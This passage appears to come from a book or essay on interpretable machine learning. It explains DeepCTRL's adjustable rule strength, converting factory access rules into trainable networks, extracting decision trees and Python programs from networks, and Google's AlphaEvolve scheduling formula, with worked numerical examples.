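A higher λ penalizes violations more heavily, but the developer has to choose λ before training. Seo and Arik (2022) point out in their post *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* that finding the best value can take many training runs.

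DeepCTRL, a method published by Seo, Arık and colleagues in 2021, lets the user change how strongly a rule influences a neural network without retraining it. The network has two parts that process the input, one for learning from the data and one for learning the rule. It multiplies the rule part's output by α, a number between 0 and 1, and the data part's output by 1 − α, then joins the results. Training weights the two kinds of error in the same way, after adjusting for their different scales. Because α changes at random throughout training, the network learns to work at many settings, and the user can choose one afterwards.

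Some rules compare two cases, such as "a missed payment never lowers the estimated risk". The program can test such a rule by changing one answer on an application and running the network again. If the risk is 0.30 without a missed payment and 0.25 with one, the violation is ReLU(0.30 − 0.25) = 0.05. If the missed payment raises the risk, the violation is zero.

Seo and colleagues tested DeepCTRL on a double pendulum with friction, whose total energy can only fall. The network predicted the pendulum's next position and speed, and they measured the share of predictions that obeyed this energy rule. On the data used to choose α, the share reached 90% only when α was above 0.6. On new data, it was 80.2%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary penalty method, whose setting was chosen in the same way.

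DeepCTRL follows the rule more often but doesn't guarantee compliance. On the first set of data, the most accurate setting obeyed the rule, a law of physics, only about 60% of the time. Seo and colleagues suggest that loan officers could rely more comfortably on a network that had learned their bank's rules. But a network that followed a rule 80.2% of the time would break it in 1,980 of every 10,000 applications.

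The adjustable setting, α, makes more sense when the rule is only sometimes useful. In another test, the rule was that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease. The network first learned from a group in which only 30% of patients fitted the rule, and there the rule made predictions worse. In a different group, 77% fitted it, and raising α steadily reduced the error. The researchers built these groups to show the effect, but patients also differ between real hospitals, and changing α is much easier than retraining the network.

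### Replacing rules a part at a time

An organisation with working rules may want to add learning without starting again. In *Towards fuzzification of adaptation rules in self-adaptive architectures*, Bureš, Hnětynka and colleagues (2021) warn that replacing such rules with an ordinary neural network can discard a large body of tested knowledge. They write that it is hard to make the network reproduce the old rules reliably, even if those rules supply the training examples.

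They use a factory in which workers need permission to enter a workplace. The rule is roughly this:

```
If it is between 20 minutes before the shift and 20 minutes after it
and the worker is at the right gate
and the worker has taken protective headgear:
    allow entry
```

Their method converts the rule into a network with the same structure and lets engineers choose which parts can learn. For example, they could let training adjust the 20-minute limits but keep the other two conditions fixed. Engineers can also cap the learning so that no amount of data moves the limits beyond an hour before or after the shift.

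Each condition produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network combines them:

permission = S(p × (time + gate + headgear − 2.5))

S is a function that turns negative numbers into values below 0.5 and positive numbers into values above 0.5, and p is a positive constant. The gate opens if permission is above 0.5. If all three conditions equal 1, the sum in the inner brackets is 0.5 and the worker can enter. If the worker has no headgear, the headgear condition is exactly 0 and the other two add up to at most 2. The sum is at most −0.5, so permission stays below 0.5.

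Training the time condition can't make the system admit a worker without headgear, because the fixed headgear condition is part of the calculation. DeepCTRL can't guarantee this kind of result because it only penalises violations. The guarantee is lost if engineers train the headgear condition too.

Bureš and colleagues first trained each version to copy the old rule, then measured how often it agreed with the rule on cases it had not seen:

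| Network | Adjustable numbers | Agreement on random cases | Agreement on simulated and random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68,353 | 99.159% | 99.393% |
| Only the time limits can learn | 2 | 98.878% | 92.867% |
| Time can learn, with several permitted periods | 21 | 99.999% | 99.993% |
| All three conditions can learn | 1,227 | 99.978% | 99.575% |

The ordinary network disagreed with the tested rule in about 8 of every 1,000 random cases, and the version with 21 adjustable numbers disagreed in about 1 of every 100,000. The version with only two adjustable numbers disagreed most often, so keeping the rule's structure doesn't automatically preserve its decisions. These figures measure how well the networks preserved the existing knowledge, not whether later learning would improve on it.

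Their other example is a system that marks students' programming homework. It sends a job to the slow queue if the teacher's own solution takes more than 60 seconds or the time limit exceeds 300 seconds. The researchers admit that both limits are educated guesses, so there is little tested knowledge to lose. The networks were correct about 85% of the time, and including the adjustable rule changed this by less than one percentage point.

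### Getting a tree or program out of a network

A learned system can also produce explicit logic, such as a decision tree, that then makes the decisions. Because the tree replaces the network rather than being fitted to explain it, the path through the tree is the actual decision path.

In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that turns a game-playing network into a decision tree. The tree plays the game, and the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation the tree reaches. VIPER adds these situations and moves to the training data and fits a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a bad move does more harm. Suppose that in Pong the network values the best and worst moves at 0.90 and 0.89 when the ball is far away, but at 0.90 and −1 when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The differences are 0.01 and 1.90, so the second situation gets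 190 times the weight. A small tree can then use its limited number of tests on the situations where the choice of move matters most.

The researchers proved that their tree for a simplified version of Pong never loses and that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. They also reported that the trees performed as well as the networks they came from. The proofs are about the trees, so nobody had to verify the networks. But the trees took quantities such as the ball's position and speed as input. A tree that worked from the pixels would have the same problem as Frosst and Hinton's tree for handwritten digits.

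Michaud and colleagues went further in 2024 and extracted Python programs from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. Suppose such a network reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. Its internal numbers might always fall near one of two points, which a program can label 0 and 1. Recording how each input changes the label gives a table with four rows:

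| State before | Input | State after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A search for a short formula that fits the table finds that the state flips whenever the input is 1. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks of this general kind, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. All the networks were small, and the method depends on finding a tidy set of internal states, which a large language model may not have.

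In 2026 two language models translated GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network into Python, although the network had so few nonzero weights that it was unusually easy to translate. Lehmann's results suggest that extraction may be unnecessary for tasks where a language model can write good Python directly.

### Google's scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs. The models propose changes to the code, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google used it to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. The rule is meant to avoid waste, such as processors that sit idle because their machine has run out of memory.

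For each machine, let c be the share of its free processing capacity that the job needs and m the share of its free memory. The rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the highest score is best. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 10 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.2 and the score is −(0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1) = −2.4. Another has 10 processors but only 10 gigabytes free. Here c is 0.2, m is 0.8 and the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left 8 idle processors with only 2 gigabytes between them.

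Google reported that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year. The company preferred it to a policy learned by a neural network partly because it performed better, and partly because engineers could read it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. An engineer can see from the formula that the last two terms penalise an uneven fit, and that a job that requests no memory would cause a division by zero. Other code therefore has to handle such jobs.

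Engineers can't tell from reading the formula whether it is the best rule, or whether it would suit another company's jobs. Google's engineers judged its performance from simulations and from using it in the company's data centres. The language models that proposed the formula are still opaque, but Google doesn't have to run them to place a job.

### When the code gets longer

Google's rule has four terms, but AlphaEvolve can also work on files with hundreds of lines, and an evaluator that scores only performance does not reward readability. Developers could add a penalty for length, as Rudin does when she searches for small decision trees, but a short program can still be hard to understand.

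XCON is a discouraging precedent, since people wrote its rules and still found the system hard to change once it had 6,200 of them. A language model can write code much faster than people can check it. If it produces 10,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer gets through 200 lines an hour, reviewing one day's output takes 50 hours. The model can also supply names and comments, but a reviewer who trusts a function called `check_guarantor` without reading it may be making the same mistake as someone who trusts the labels on a diagram.

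Long code still has some advantages over a network's weights. Engineers can search it for every use of an applicant's address, test one function separately, or compare two versions line by line. These methods help only if the program keeps its functions reasonably separate, and the successful examples above are too small to show whether machine-written programs will do so as they grow. If a program becomes too long to read, engineers can still check its results before they take effect, as Sha did with the fast sorting program.
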